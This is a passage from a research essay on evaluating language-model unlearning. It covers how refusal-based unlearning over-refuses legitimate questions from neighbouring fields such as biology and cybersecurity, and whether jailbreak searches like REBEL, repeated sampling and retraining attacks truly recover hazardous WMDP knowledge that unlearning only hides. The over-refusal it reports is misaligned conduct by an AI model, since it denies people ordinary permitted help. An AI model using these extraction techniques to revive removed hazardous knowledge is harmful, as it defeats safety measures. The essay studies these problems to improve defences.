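Consider an invented mix of 10,000 questions to a chatbot. Ten concern forgotten material, 500 are neighbouring questions and 9,490 are unrelated. Suppose the model refuses all ten forgotten questions, 4.2% of the neighbouring ones, as in the JensUn test, and 0.1% of the unrelated ones, which is an assumed figure. The number of legitimate questions it refuses is

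$$500\times0.042+9{,}490\times0.001=21+9.5\approx30$$

The model declines about 30 legitimate questions along with 10 that it should decline, so only a quarter of its refusals are correct. The lowest rate in the JensUn test, 0.5%, would reduce the number of legitimate questions declined to about 12, and the highest, 9.0%, would raise it to about 54. The rate for unrelated questions matters just as much because there are so many of them. Raising that rate from 0.1% to 0.5% would increase the number of legitimate questions declined from about 30 to about 68.

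A developer could accurately describe the same model as declining 0.3% of legitimate questions, but that figure doesn't show whose questions are declined most often. About 21 of the 30 false refusals are among the 5% of questions that are close to the forgotten subject. Many of those questions will come from biologists and students if the subject is hazardous biology, or from people who protect computer systems if it is cybersecurity.

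Refusals can also weaken privacy. Au and colleagues showed in September 2026 that an unusual refusal can reveal what a developer removed.

### When a false refusal is the cheaper mistake

Supporters of refusal can reply that a leak does more harm than an unanswered question. In the invented example, refusing is worthwhile if one leak does more than about three times the harm of one false refusal. Hazardous knowledge easily meets that condition, because a single leak could contribute to a catastrophe, while a student who gets a refusal can usually look in a textbook. A patient's diagnosis or the details of a confidential merger would probably meet it too, since nobody can take the information back once it is out.

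The condition is harder to meet for copyright. A model that reveals a plot detail from a novel does the publisher little harm, especially when thousands of reviews include it. Zhong and colleagues warn that a model made to forget Harry Potter might also refuse questions about *Fantastic Beasts*, a related series. A developer who mainly wants to stop the model from reproducing long passages would gain very little from such refusals.

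This reply also depends on refusals stopping the leaks. REBEL recovered answers to 22% of the forgotten questions from refusal-trained models. If the ten forgotten questions in the example came from people with similar tools, the model would withhold answers to only about eight of them, and it would still decline 30 legitimate questions. Refusing makes more sense when most people who ask about the forgotten material are merely curious and will give up after one attempt.

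A false refusal can do less harm than a confident error, because the user can see it and knows to rephrase the question or look elsewhere. This argument is strong in medical, legal and biographical reference, where people may act on a false answer. It is much weaker in brainstorming or fiction, where an invented detail does little harm and a refusal interrupts the work. It also fails when the user needs an answer immediately and has nobody else to ask, because the delay can be as harmful as a mistake.

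The case against refusing is weaker when it blames refusals for all the damage to answers on neighbouring questions. In Singh and colleagues' history test, NPO and SimNPO don't train the model to refuse, yet both lost more accuracy on neighbouring questions than JensUn did. The RMU model that failed the chlorophyll question wasn't trained to refuse either. A developer who gives up refusals to protect legitimate questions may therefore get wrong or broken answers to some of those questions instead.

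## Whether a recovered answer proves the knowledge was still there

The argument that unlearning only hides knowledge depends on leak rates, which count correct answers about the forgotten material. Any estimate of how much refusals protect depends on them too. But a model can answer correctly by guessing, by inferring the answer from the question or from facts it retains, or by repeating something in the prompt. The model that scores the replies can also score a wrong answer as a leak.

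### Repeated guesses

On a question with four options, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent random guesses is right is $1-0.75^k$, or about 0.94 for ten guesses. If a question counts as leaked when any of ten attack attempts gets it right, the measured leak rate could therefore be about 94% for a model with none of the tested knowledge.

This matters for REBEL, an automated jailbreak search, because it can try up to 4,220 prompts on each question. Rybak and colleagues ran it on 100 WMDP biology questions, using Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. An attempt succeeded if the model rated the right letter as the most likely answer. The middle columns show results for repeated attempts without refining the prompt. UNDIAL trains a model to match a version of its own earlier predictions in which the answers to be forgotten have lower scores.

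| Unlearning method | Ordinary question | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training (ordinary loss) | 32% | 50% | 66% | 93% |
| UNDIAL | 26% | 33% | 51% | 85% |
| Refusal training (preference version) | 28% | 31% | 58% | 69% |
| NPO | 25% | 32% | 44% | 60% |
| SimNPO | 22% | 22% | 26% | 33% |
| Gradient difference | 21% | 23% | 24% | 31% |

Most figures in the ten-attempt column are far below the roughly 94% that independent guesses would produce, and SimNPO's score did not change. A model usually keeps the same top choice when someone repeats a question, so a thousand attempts may amount to little more than one guess. Luck alone can't explain the large gains.

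But a flat score doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. On two unrelated questions, the SimNPO model gave probabilities of 0.85 and 0.82 to option B, and 0.11 and 0.14 to option D. It seems to favor B regardless of the question, much as the models in Gu and colleagues' tests chose an option by its position. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with NPO on Zephyr-7B, which stayed at 26% no matter how many replies they sampled. They think the training was so aggressive that it disrupted the model's ability to choose an answer.

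The highest REBEL scores are also suspicious. In Gu and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 answered 71.1% of the biology questions correctly before unlearning. An attack can't recover more than the model knew, so 93% is too high unless the original model also knew answers it didn't give when asked normally. Running REBEL on the original model would help settle this, but Rybak and colleagues report no such result. The low scores for gradient difference and SimNPO are hard to distinguish from chance, because guessing on 100 questions would usually give a score between about 17% and 33%.

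### Answers a model can work out

Some TOFU answers can be inferred from the author's name. In one of REBEL's published successes, a model said that Rajeev Majumdar's novels were set in a South Asian country. In the Massachusetts and Microsoft study, a reply that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti is male counted as a leak, with a score of 0.953.

A model can also use facts about the remaining authors to guess the unlearned answers. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on between 100 and 500 of them. Its accuracy also rose on unseen questions about other invented people. GPT-4 wrote all the biographies, so they probably share patterns that a model can learn. A model that has unlearned two authors still knows 198 others,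 so it should guess better about the missing two than a model that never learned about any of them.

WMDP has other shortcuts besides picking the longest option. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that options such as "All of the above" are usually right. A small Gemma model in that paper answered 172 questions correctly in every ordering of the options, and it still did so for 39 of them when the question was missing.

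O'Brien and colleagues identified 405 biology questions, out of 1,273, that three models all answered correctly without seeing the question. A model that got those 405 right and guessed on the other 868 would score

$$\frac{405+0.25\times868}{1{,}273}\approx49\%$$

For a model that is good at tests, 49% is a much better baseline than 25%, though it may be too high for a model that knows no biology, because knowing some biology makes it easier to spot the plausible option. The higher baseline weakens Łucki and colleagues' result, in which a jailbreak raised the RMU model's accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%. RMU had apparently left the model unable to use the shortcuts, so a prompt that only restored its test-taking skill could account for much of the gain. Repeating the attack on the 868 harder questions would show how much of the gain remains.

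### Prompts that carry the answer

REBEL gives the hidden answer to the model that writes its prompts. For TOFU, the instructions prohibit including the answer in a prompt, but the model sometimes includes it anyway. In one example, the hidden answer was that the author Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi, and that its landscape shaped her understanding of geology. The successful prompt mentioned both Karachi and her writing about geology. The reply repeated both details and scored 0.95.

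Hints can be less obvious. One refusal-trained model named Star Wars as an author's specialty after the prompt implied that the answer was a fictional universe. Star Wars is a natural reply to that hint, even though few people would guess it from the author's name.

On WMDP, the prompt writer knows which option is right and rewrites the question to favour it. In two of the three published examples, the rewrite changes the question's meaning, so a model that chooses the right letter hasn't necessarily answered the original question.

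Automated searches that add a string of tokens to the question could also introduce information through that string. Feng and colleagues estimated the capacity of the 100-token string that Łucki and colleagues used. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, it can hold about $100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx1{,}500$ bits, slightly more than the $1{,}300\times0.55\times\log_2 4=1{,}430$ bits needed to specify the right option for 55% of about 1,300 questions.

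The string is therefore long enough to contain the answers, but it may not contain them. The search used fewer than ten questions, and it is hard to see how it could have encoded the answers to the rest. Feng and colleagues tried to show that a search could do this. They trained a copy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then searched for a string using that copy and seven questions. When they gave the string to the original Llama model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

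They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge, but their experiment has the same ambiguity as the attacks they criticise. The original model started well above chance, so the string may have brought out biology knowledge it already contained.

Their comparison of answer formats gives more reason to doubt that the attack recovers knowledge. With the jailbreak, accuracy was 53.9% when Feng and colleagues scored the letter the model chose, but 26.3% when they scored the answer it wrote. The jailbreak string evidently helped the model pick letters but did little to help it state the facts.

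### Errors by the judge

In the Massachusetts and Microsoft study, Gupta and colleagues counted a reply as a leak if the judge scored it above 0.2. A human reader who had not seen the scores agreed with the judge on only seven of ten replies.

The judge counted wrong answers as leaks and missed a correct one. One model said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. The judge gave this reply 0.739, more than the 0.646 it gave another reply that correctly named the author's literary prize. A wrong answer about an author's genre scored 0.213 and also counted as a leak, while a correct statement about an author's identity scored 0.190 and didn't. No threshold classifies more than eight of the ten correctly.

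The human reader found no leak in four of the ten replies, but the judge had flagged two of those four as leaks. If the judge were wrong that often on such replies throughout the study, a model that revealed nothing would still have an attack success rate of 50%. Ten hand-picked replies are too few to establish the judge's error rate or to rule out a high one.

Gupta and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.92 between the judge's scores and ROUGE, the measure of shared wording. This is weak support for the judge's scores, because shared wording may have caused the judge's error. The false answer about the parents followed the same sentence pattern as the true one.

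REBEL's judge was stricter, with instructions that required a full name, an exact phrase or a very close paraphrase. An expert reviewer found no false leaks among the highest scores, and Rybak and colleagues think the judge's errors mostly make the leak rate too low. Their Karachi example supports this view, since the model had already named the city in reply to the ordinary question, but that reply scored only 0.20.

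But they also found a false leak. The hidden answer was that there was no public information about whether Moshe Ben-David, another invented author, was working on a new book. A model made up a book title, and the judge counted it as a leak.

Even very rare errors matter when a search makes thousands of attempts. If the judge wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of replies, the chance of at least one false leak on a question is

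$$1-(1-f)^{4220}$$

If the judge's errors are independent and the search uses all its attempts, one error in 17,000 replies would produce a leak rate of 22%, the rate REBEL reported for refusal-trained models on TOFU. Reading a few hundred replies could not rule out such a small error rate. The search also keeps the prompts whose replies score highest, so it favours replies wrongly scored as leaks as well as real leaks. In practice, the errors probably cluster on questions with vague answers, so fewer questions would be wrongly counted as leaked.

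### The model that never learned the material

The most useful control is to run the same attack on a model that never learned the material. Any apparent leak from that model must come from a guess, an inference, a hint in the prompt or an error by the judge. If the unlearned model leaks no more often than the control model, the attack gives no evidence of surviving knowledge. If the attack uses an adaptive search, researchers need to rerun the whole search on the control model, because prompts tailored to the unlearned model may not work as well on it.

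Neither study attacked a model trained without the forgotten data. Rybak and colleagues attacked only unlearned models. Gupta and colleagues had a model trained without data on the two forgotten authors, which they needed to calculate forget quality, but they did not attack it.

The paper's main reference point is the 87.5% success rate on the "unprotected base model". This is probably the model that had learned all 200 authors, but the paper also uses "base" for the Llama model before it learned about any of them. If the 87.5% came from that earlier model, the attack registered leaks of knowledge the model never had.

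Reisizadeh and colleagues did include the control. They used no jailbreaks, only repeated sampling. For each of the 400 questions in TOFU's 10% split, they generated 200 replies and used a language model to check whether each reply implied the true answer. If $c$ of the 200 did, the estimated chance of at least one leak in $k$ replies is

$$1-\binom{200-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{200}{k}$$

If two of 200 replies leak, this is 0.01 for a single reply and 0.87 for 128. The table gives the average over all questions, for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with highly random sampling. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO.

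| Model | 1 reply | 8 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Never trained on the forget set | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

The never-trained model "leaked" on 62% of the questions when it had 128 tries. Without that row, NPO's 0.745 would look like a disaster. With it, the relevant quantity is how much of the advantage from training survived:

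$$\frac{L_{\text{unlearned}}-L_{\text{never trained}}}{L_{\text{original}}-L_{\text{never trained}}}$$

where each $L$ is a model's leak rate. For 128 replies, this gives 47% for NPO and 81% for gradient difference, so both appear to have kept a good deal of what they were meant to forget. BLUR-NPO leaked less than the never-trained model at every number of replies, so these results give no sign that it kept anything. Reisizadeh and colleagues say that current methods provide only an illusion of forgetting, which their own control supports for some methods and not for others.

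One of their news questions produced a false leak. It asked for the new number of a Polish bus route to the town of Hel, which used to be numbered 666. A model that had never seen the story gave the right answer, 669, in one of 64 replies.

Dorna and colleagues ran a similar test of a simple jailbreak on the 60 models they had used to check other measures. They gave every model the same jailbreak prompt and measured how much wording each reply shared with the true answer. The test separated models with the knowledge from those without it with a score of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for ordinary questions. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, repeated the test and got only 0.757, which means that a model without the knowledge outscores one with it about a quarter of the time.

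REBEL might do better than a fixed prompt scored by shared wording, which is a much cruder method. Researchers could check this by running REBEL on the same 60 models. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) has already extended this kind of test to measures used for image-and-text models.

WMDP has no exact control, because nobody has a copy of Llama 3 or Zephyr that never learned biology. The closest substitutes are O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. A jailbreak search had only a small effect on them, which suggests that such a search can't produce a large gain when a model lacks the knowledge. This somewhat supports Łucki and colleagues' view that the knowledge was still in the RMU model, although the models and question formats differed. It is weaker evidence about REBEL, because REBEL's prompt writer knows the answers.

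The control can also change the conclusion outside language models. *UNO* (2025) further trained unlearned image generators and found that they recovered less than a retrained model did on handwritten digits, but more on celebrity faces.

### When an attack fails

Failed attacks are even harder to interpret, as RMU's short-lived resistance to automated searches showed. Rybak and colleagues compared three versions of their search on one SimNPO model and recovered 42%, 47.5% and 51% of the same 200 answers. Someone who ran only the weakest version would have counted some recoverable answers as forgotten.

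A damaged model can also appear to have forgotten. When Reisizadeh and colleagues asked the NPO version of Zephyr open-ended biology questions, it scored zero for leakage because it wrote gibberish.

Changing the answer format can even reverse a comparison between methods. Feng and colleagues measured the shortest addition to the prompt that still brought out the right answer. When the model had to choose a letter, both RMU and NPO made extraction only slightly harder than on the original model. When it had to write the answer on the biology questions, RMU made extraction harder, but NPO made it easier than before unlearning.

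### What a sound test would report

A sound test would report leak rates for the original model, the unlearned model and a model never trained on the material, using the same attack, judge and number of attempts for each. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) likewise argues that researchers should compare an unlearned model with a retrained one instead of relying on the unlearned model's outputs alone. Reporting the rates after one, ten and a thousand attempts would let readers distinguish a model that leaks readily from one that leaks only after many attempts.

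The test questions should have specific answers that nobody could infer from a name or find by elimination. Lee and colleagues score only the words that carry the key fact, since a model can predict the rest of the sentence without knowing that fact. Before testing for recovery, *Erase or Hide?* (2025) excludes questions that the unlearned model answered correctly by chance.

Researchers should also publish what the attacker knew. Feng and colleagues recommend stating a limit on how much information an attack may add and reporting results in several answer formats. If an attack supplies some of the forgotten material, only answers it didn't supply should count. Singh and colleagues scored their test of retraining on part of the forget set this way. If an automated judge scores the replies, several people should check a random sample of them to estimate how often it flags false leaks and misses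 real ones.

A report of no leaks needs the same detail. If an attack fails on all 100 randomly chosen questions, its true success rate could still be about 3%, and a different attack could do much better.

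## What the inside of unlearned models shows

Failed jailbreaks can't prove that a model has lost the knowledge. To tell whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed, researchers also examine the model itself, including the probabilities it assigns to possible replies and how quickly it relearns the unlearned material.

The essay *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* describes an experiment that shows why testing a model's replies is not enough to tell whether a capability has been removed. The researchers trained two student models to copy the outputs of a teacher model that lacked a certain capability. One student started from random weights, and the other started from weights that already encoded the capability. Both ended up with the same outputs as the teacher, so no test of their replies could have distinguished them. When the researchers then taught the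 capability to all three models, the teacher and the first student learned it slowly, at about the same rate, while the second student learned it quickly.

### Scoring the whole answer

The broadest look inside unlearned models so far is in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had undergone unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP and concluded that most of the unlearning methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

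A model can fail WMDP's usual letter test for reasons unrelated to knowledge, such as a bias towards one option. Shone and Dunlap also ran a version without the letters, comparing the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each answer. Suppose unlearning has cut the probability of the right answer to one in a million, but the wrong answers each have a probability of one in ten million. The model will almost never write any of these answers, but it still ranks the right one first.

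The detailed figures come from a Chinese news report on the study, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). On the 1,987-question letter test, some unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. On the full-answer test, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

Luck can't explain that result, since a model with no knowledge would rank the right answer first about a quarter of the time. Shortcuts are a more serious worry, because the questions a model got right before unlearning will include many that can be guessed without the knowledge being tested. But O'Brien and colleagues scored their filtered models in a similar way, on biology questions chosen to be hard to guess, and those models did no better than chance. Removing the list of options seems to make test-taking skill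 much less useful.

Ranking the right answer first among four candidates shows only limited knowledge, because a model that can do this may still be unable to state the fact, let alone use it.

### Two ways of hiding an answer

Shone and Dunlap also compared the models' neurons before and after unlearning. A neuron is a unit that becomes active on certain inputs and adds a fixed contribution to the model's running calculation. According to 新智元, they found two kinds of hiding.

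In the first kind, the model works normally until the text turns to cybersecurity, which triggers a strong internal signal that disrupts its computation before it can form an answer. Shone and Dunlap call this mechanism "backdoor"-like, after the hidden behaviours that an attacker can plant in a model and trigger with a cue. The methods that looked most successful on the letter test belong to this group.

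According to *Unlearning via RMU Is Mostly Shallow*, an RMU model fills its internal computation with "junk" when it reads hazardous text. This would explain why Ling and colleagues' RMU model wrote gibberish when a harmless question followed a remark about biosecurity.

The second kind of hiding happens near the output. In models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR, the right answer seems to form partway through the model's dozens of layers and then fall behind other answers in the last ones. Some neurons that were already active on all text became 3 to 50 times as active, and with TAR the increase could reach several hundred times. *Erase or Hide?* similarly reports that common methods create "spurious unlearning neurons" whose negative influence hides the knowledge instead of erasing it.

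This is unsurprising, because gradient ascent and NPO reward the model for giving the old answer a low probability, and suppressing the answer just before the output is probably the easiest way to do that. Turning up neurons that affect every sentence might also be why these methods so often produce broken text. At least for cybersecurity, the new evidence counts against Łucki and colleagues' earlier view that NPO showed signs of deeper unlearning.

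The researchers reversed part of the internal change in models from two other methods, K-FADE and CUT. The models then ranked the right answer first 72% to 84% of the time, up from 32% to 47%. Because the earlier rates were below half, these models were probably not among the 14. If so, 14 is too low a count of the models that kept their knowledge.

Shone and Dunlap's companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), suggests why it is hard to remove a fact cleanly. Each fact is spread over many neurons, and a single neuron can contribute to more than one fact. One neuron in a Llama model adds the word "John" for questions about both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel. Disabling that neuron to remove hacking knowledge might damage an answer about the Bible. 新智元 reports that for 15 of 18 test facts, the researchers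 had to change between 44 and 273 neurons before the model lost the fact.

The same experiments suggest how a model behaves when it has really forgotten a fact. After the researchers disabled neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model answered "Borges", another famous Latin American writer, rather than "García Márquez" or "I don't know". A model that has truly lost a fact may therefore need separate training to say that it doesn't know, as supporters of "I don't know" responses have argued.

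### Asking about facts that nobody retaught

Retraining is the other main way to look for hidden knowledge. But if a model is retrained on the forgotten facts and then recalls them, it may have simply learned them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by retraining on some of the forgotten facts and testing only the others.

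They begin with a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has unlearned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If removal was complete, the weights would be the same, apart from random variation in training, whichever year was correct. In symbols,

$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0$$

where $\theta$ is the original set of weights, $U(\theta)$ is the set after unlearning, $Y$ is the right answer, and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

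Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a test. They unlearn a set of facts, retrain the model on four-fifths of them, and ask about the remaining fifth. In most of their experiments, they retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157. The facts have to be independent, like the exact years of unrelated historical events, so that learning the first group wouldn't help a model guess the second. If the model recovers the held-out facts, the retraining can only have made it give answers that were already in its weights.

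They ran the test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three kinds of material from its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, categories of the MMLU exam, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions taken out. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient difference, and training on randomly chosen wrong answers. Unlearning used plain statements of the facts, while the retraining and the final test used multiple-choice questions. The main score is

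$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge. Deeb and Roger conclude that most of the information was hidden rather than removed.

The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge was recovered, because it isn't corrected for guessing. If the original model answers 64% of four-option questions correctly, random guessing would score 25%, which is a recovery rate of 39%. A recovery rate of 88% would correspond to an accuracy of about 56%, which is 80% of the way from guessing to the original score and still a very poor result for methods meant to remove knowledge.

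The result was different for invented facts, which retraining did not recover. Deeb and Roger trained the model on randomly generated names and years of birth, then unlearned them. In the first version of the experiment, retraining recovered the held-out answers. After a reviewer's comment, they discovered that some names appeared more than once with different birth years, and when they repeated the experiment with corrected data, retraining no longer recovered the answers. They now warn that tests on facts taught in a late, separate phase of training may overestimate how well unlearning works.

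TOFU is that kind of test, so real biographies and hazardous knowledge could be harder to remove than its results suggest. It is odd, then, that jailbreaks got so many answers out of TOFU models. One reason may be that many details about TOFU's authors can be inferred, unlike a random birthday. The wording of the facts may matter too, and one experiment with birthdays is weak evidence for a general rule.

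### Whether forgetting is a kind of refusal

Łucki and colleagues found unlearning about as easy to undo as ordinary safety training, so perhaps an unlearned model has only learned to refuse in a less obvious way. If so, disabling its refusal behaviour should bring the knowledge back. A small experiment in 2026 tested this on six unlearned versions of Llama 3, using the biology part of WMDP.

Refusal could be disabled cleanly in only one of the six models, a variant of RMU. Its refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to zero, but its score on the biology questions did not improve. The margin of error ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. Forgetting and refusing therefore appear to be separate, at least in that model.

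The other five versions gave no clear answer. In an ordinary RMU model, refusals only partly disappeared. Three more models, two unlearned with forms of NPO and one with gradient difference, wrote text too broken to interpret. The last had been trained to say "I don't know" about biology, and of all the versions it is the one where refusal is most likely to explain the forgetting. But this training had also removed its refusals of harmful requests, so there were none left to disable. The original model declined 98% of such requests and this version declined none. Saying "I don't know" may also depend on a different mechanism from refusing to help, so we can learn little about refusal training from this experiment.

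Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, provide better evidence that methods like RMU don't need refusal. In place of the random direction that RMU pushes activations towards, they used directions that represent a particular concept, such as truthfulness or positive sentiment. On Zephyr-7B, whose WMDP accuracy was 54.4% before unlearning, the results were:

| Direction of the push | WMDP accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
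|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.4% | 58.4% |
| Random | 25.6% | 55.9% |
| Truthfulness | 28.2% | 54.9% |
| Positive sentiment | 26.5% | 54.8% |

Forgetting was about the same for each concept, but the side effects depended on which one was chosen. The truthfulness version did better than the original model on a test of common misconceptions, and the sentiment version labelled many more negative reviews as positive. Dang and colleagues list refusal among the behaviours that a developer can add this way. On this account, the strong signal blocks access to the knowledge whether or not the developer also adds refusal.

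However, when Gu and colleagues pushed activations towards a refusal direction without first applying RMU, multiple-choice accuracy did not fall. The size of the push may explain the difference, since RMU's inventors thought that size mattered more than direction.

None of this means the knowledge has gone. In the 2026 experiment on Llama 3, further training on school mathematics problems, which contain no biology, raised the RMU model's biology score from 28% to nearly 70%, close to the original model's 73%. The model probably did not relearn biology from mathematics problems.

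But a restored score can overstate how much knowledge has returned. After a different internal change raised the scores of two RMU-type models, the experimenter read the models' reasoning for a sample of the regained answers. The reasoning supported the answer in only 40% to 47% of cases. Even for answers that had been right throughout, it did so in only 60% to 63%, so unlearning had already caused much of the confusion.

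### Knowledge that did not return

Some recent methods do much better on Deeb and Roger's test. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) starts from the idea that ordinary unlearning disturbs a lot of internal activity unrelated to the target. This damages the model and makes the forgetting easier to undo. CIR filters out the unrelated activity before each weight update.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, combined CIR with a method of their own, minor component unlearning or MCU. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, and across many texts these lists vary a great deal in a few directions and very little in the rest. Xiao and colleagues found that existing methods mostly change the few large directions, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of those changes. Their theory puts the share of the change that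 retraining reverses along one direction at roughly

$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the amount of variation in that direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. By the time retraining has reversed 95% of the change in one direction, it will have reversed only about 3% in a direction with a hundredth of the variation. MCU therefore leaves the large directions out when it measures progress on forgetting, so that training has to change the small ones.

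They tested the combination on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Each cell shows accuracy on the held-out questions, first after unlearning and then after retraining on the other forgotten facts. MLP Breaking trains parts of the model to produce outputs unrelated to their old ones.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
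| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

The RMU row confirms the 2024 finding, since retraining restored 90% of the accuracy that RMU had removed in cybersecurity and 62% in biology. In the last row, retraining restored 18% in cybersecurity and 9% in biology. On a test of 157 questions, the size that Deeb and Roger used, a model that guessed every answer would typically score within about 3.5 points of 25%, so the final biology score of 26.4% gives no sign of surviving knowledge. The final cybersecurity score of 31.6% is outside that range and may reflect some surviving knowledge.

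Xiao and colleagues' models seem to have lost the answers without much other damage, at least as measured by MMLU. They scored between 63.8% and 64.7%, compared with 65.1% for the original. This counts against the essay on distillation, which argues that robust unlearning after training may not be achievable, at least not efficiently, and that a model must be damaged considerably before it permanently loses a capability.

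Their formula describes how slowly retraining undoes a change, but a change that is slow to undo could still leave the knowledge in the weights. Deeb and Roger raised this objection to tests that measure how long a model takes to relearn, and it seems to apply to their own test when a developer has designed the unlearning method to resist retraining. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation focuses on relearning and that jailbreaks might require further defences. The full-answer test that Shone and Dunlap used would be a natural next check, because it doesn't depend on retraining.

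The result also depends on the method's settings. When Xiao and colleagues left out the fewest directions they tried, the biology score after retraining was 36.7% instead of 26.4%. *Mechanistic Unlearning* likewise found that robustness differed starkly depending on how the researchers chose which parts of the model to train.

### The models that researchers can open

Nearly all this evidence comes from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Xiao and colleagues repeated their tests on Gemma and Qwen models, but those were the same size as the Llama model. The most capable commercial models are much larger, and outsiders can't examine their neurons or retrain them freely. Removal might be harder in a larger model if it stores each fact in more places, or easier if it separates topics more cleanly.

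Researchers can look inside models whose weights are public. Hidden knowledge also matters most in these models, because anyone can download the weights and retrain them, which people who use a model only through a company's website can't do. The developer of a closed model could run the held-out-fact test itself and publish the recovery rate without releasing the weights.

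## Whether a model can resist extraction without declining more often

Training a model to refuse more jailbreaks has often made it refuse more legitimate questions too. Some of these false refusals may be unavoidable, because forgotten and retained knowledge overlap. The rest may come from poor training, in which case better examples or a better loss function could reduce both leaks and false refusals. Results from 2024 to 2026 suggest that poor training causes most of the false refusals, though few of the improved methods have been rigorously tested against jailbreaks.

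### Where the overlap is real

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget the year a woman was born but keep the year she died and her age at death. Anyone who gets those two facts can work out her birth year. Whatever loss function the developer uses, they have to give up one of the retained facts or accept that the birth year can leak.

Most overlap is less strict. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that forgetting and retaining require different kinds of generalisation. The list of facts to forget is short, but the model has to forget each one however a user asks about it. Nobody can list all the facts to keep, so the model has to generalise from a small sample, the retain set, to everything else it knows. The retain set also determines how far the forgetting spreads. If a developer wants a model to forget a shuttle disaster and the retain set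 has no other facts about that shuttle, nothing in the training protects the model's other knowledge of it.

Their training and test questions, called SUITE, apply this idea. They divide one topic, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, into 25 facts. They test each fact with direct questions, reversed questions that give the fact and ask for the event, and indirect questions that give clues without naming the event. A fact counts as forgotten only if no version of any question gets the model to reveal it.

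The retained questions range from other facts about the same shuttle to unrelated accidents. Some share only their form with a forget-set question, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres, or only a word, such as the depth of Challenger Deep, an ocean trench.

Peleg and colleagues used several methods to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on SUITE and on a version of the older history questions that Singh and colleagues wrote for JensUn. They tested each trained model on SUITE. JensUn++, their revision of JensUn, produces complete refusals, while JensUn often wrote "No idea" and then continued with irrelevant text.

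| Method | Facts leaked (older data) | Retained questions answered (older data) | Facts leaked (SUITE) | Retained questions answered (SUITE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 100% | 51.1% | 100% | 51.1% |
| Gradient difference | 16% | 23.8% | 4% | 45.2% |
| NPO | 96% | 40.8% | 12% | 39.8% |
| RMU | 100% | 46.9% | 100% | 49.8% |
| JensUn | 12% | 45.7% | 0% | 49.1% |
| JensUn++ | 4% | 47.1% | 0% | 50.5% |

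New examples improved both columns at once for gradient difference and both versions of JensUn, so the trade-off is not entirely inherent. RMU still leaked every fact with the new examples.

Part of the gain comes from training on question types used in the test. NPO's leaks on reversed questions fell from 92% to zero, but SUITE's training data includes reversed questions. The indirect questions are a fairer test because no model was trained on them. Peleg and colleagues found that NPO's leaks on direct and indirect questions combined fell from 28% to 12%, a smaller but still useful improvement.

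### Penalising refusals of retained questions

Yuan, Pang and colleagues found that the usual retain loss is flawed because it rewards the correct answer without directly penalizing a refusal. During refusal training on TOFU's 5% split, the model refused most of the retained questions as well as most of the forgotten ones. Its replies to retained questions therefore lost their overlap with the correct answers almost as fast as its replies to forgotten ones, even though the probability of the original answers hardly changed.

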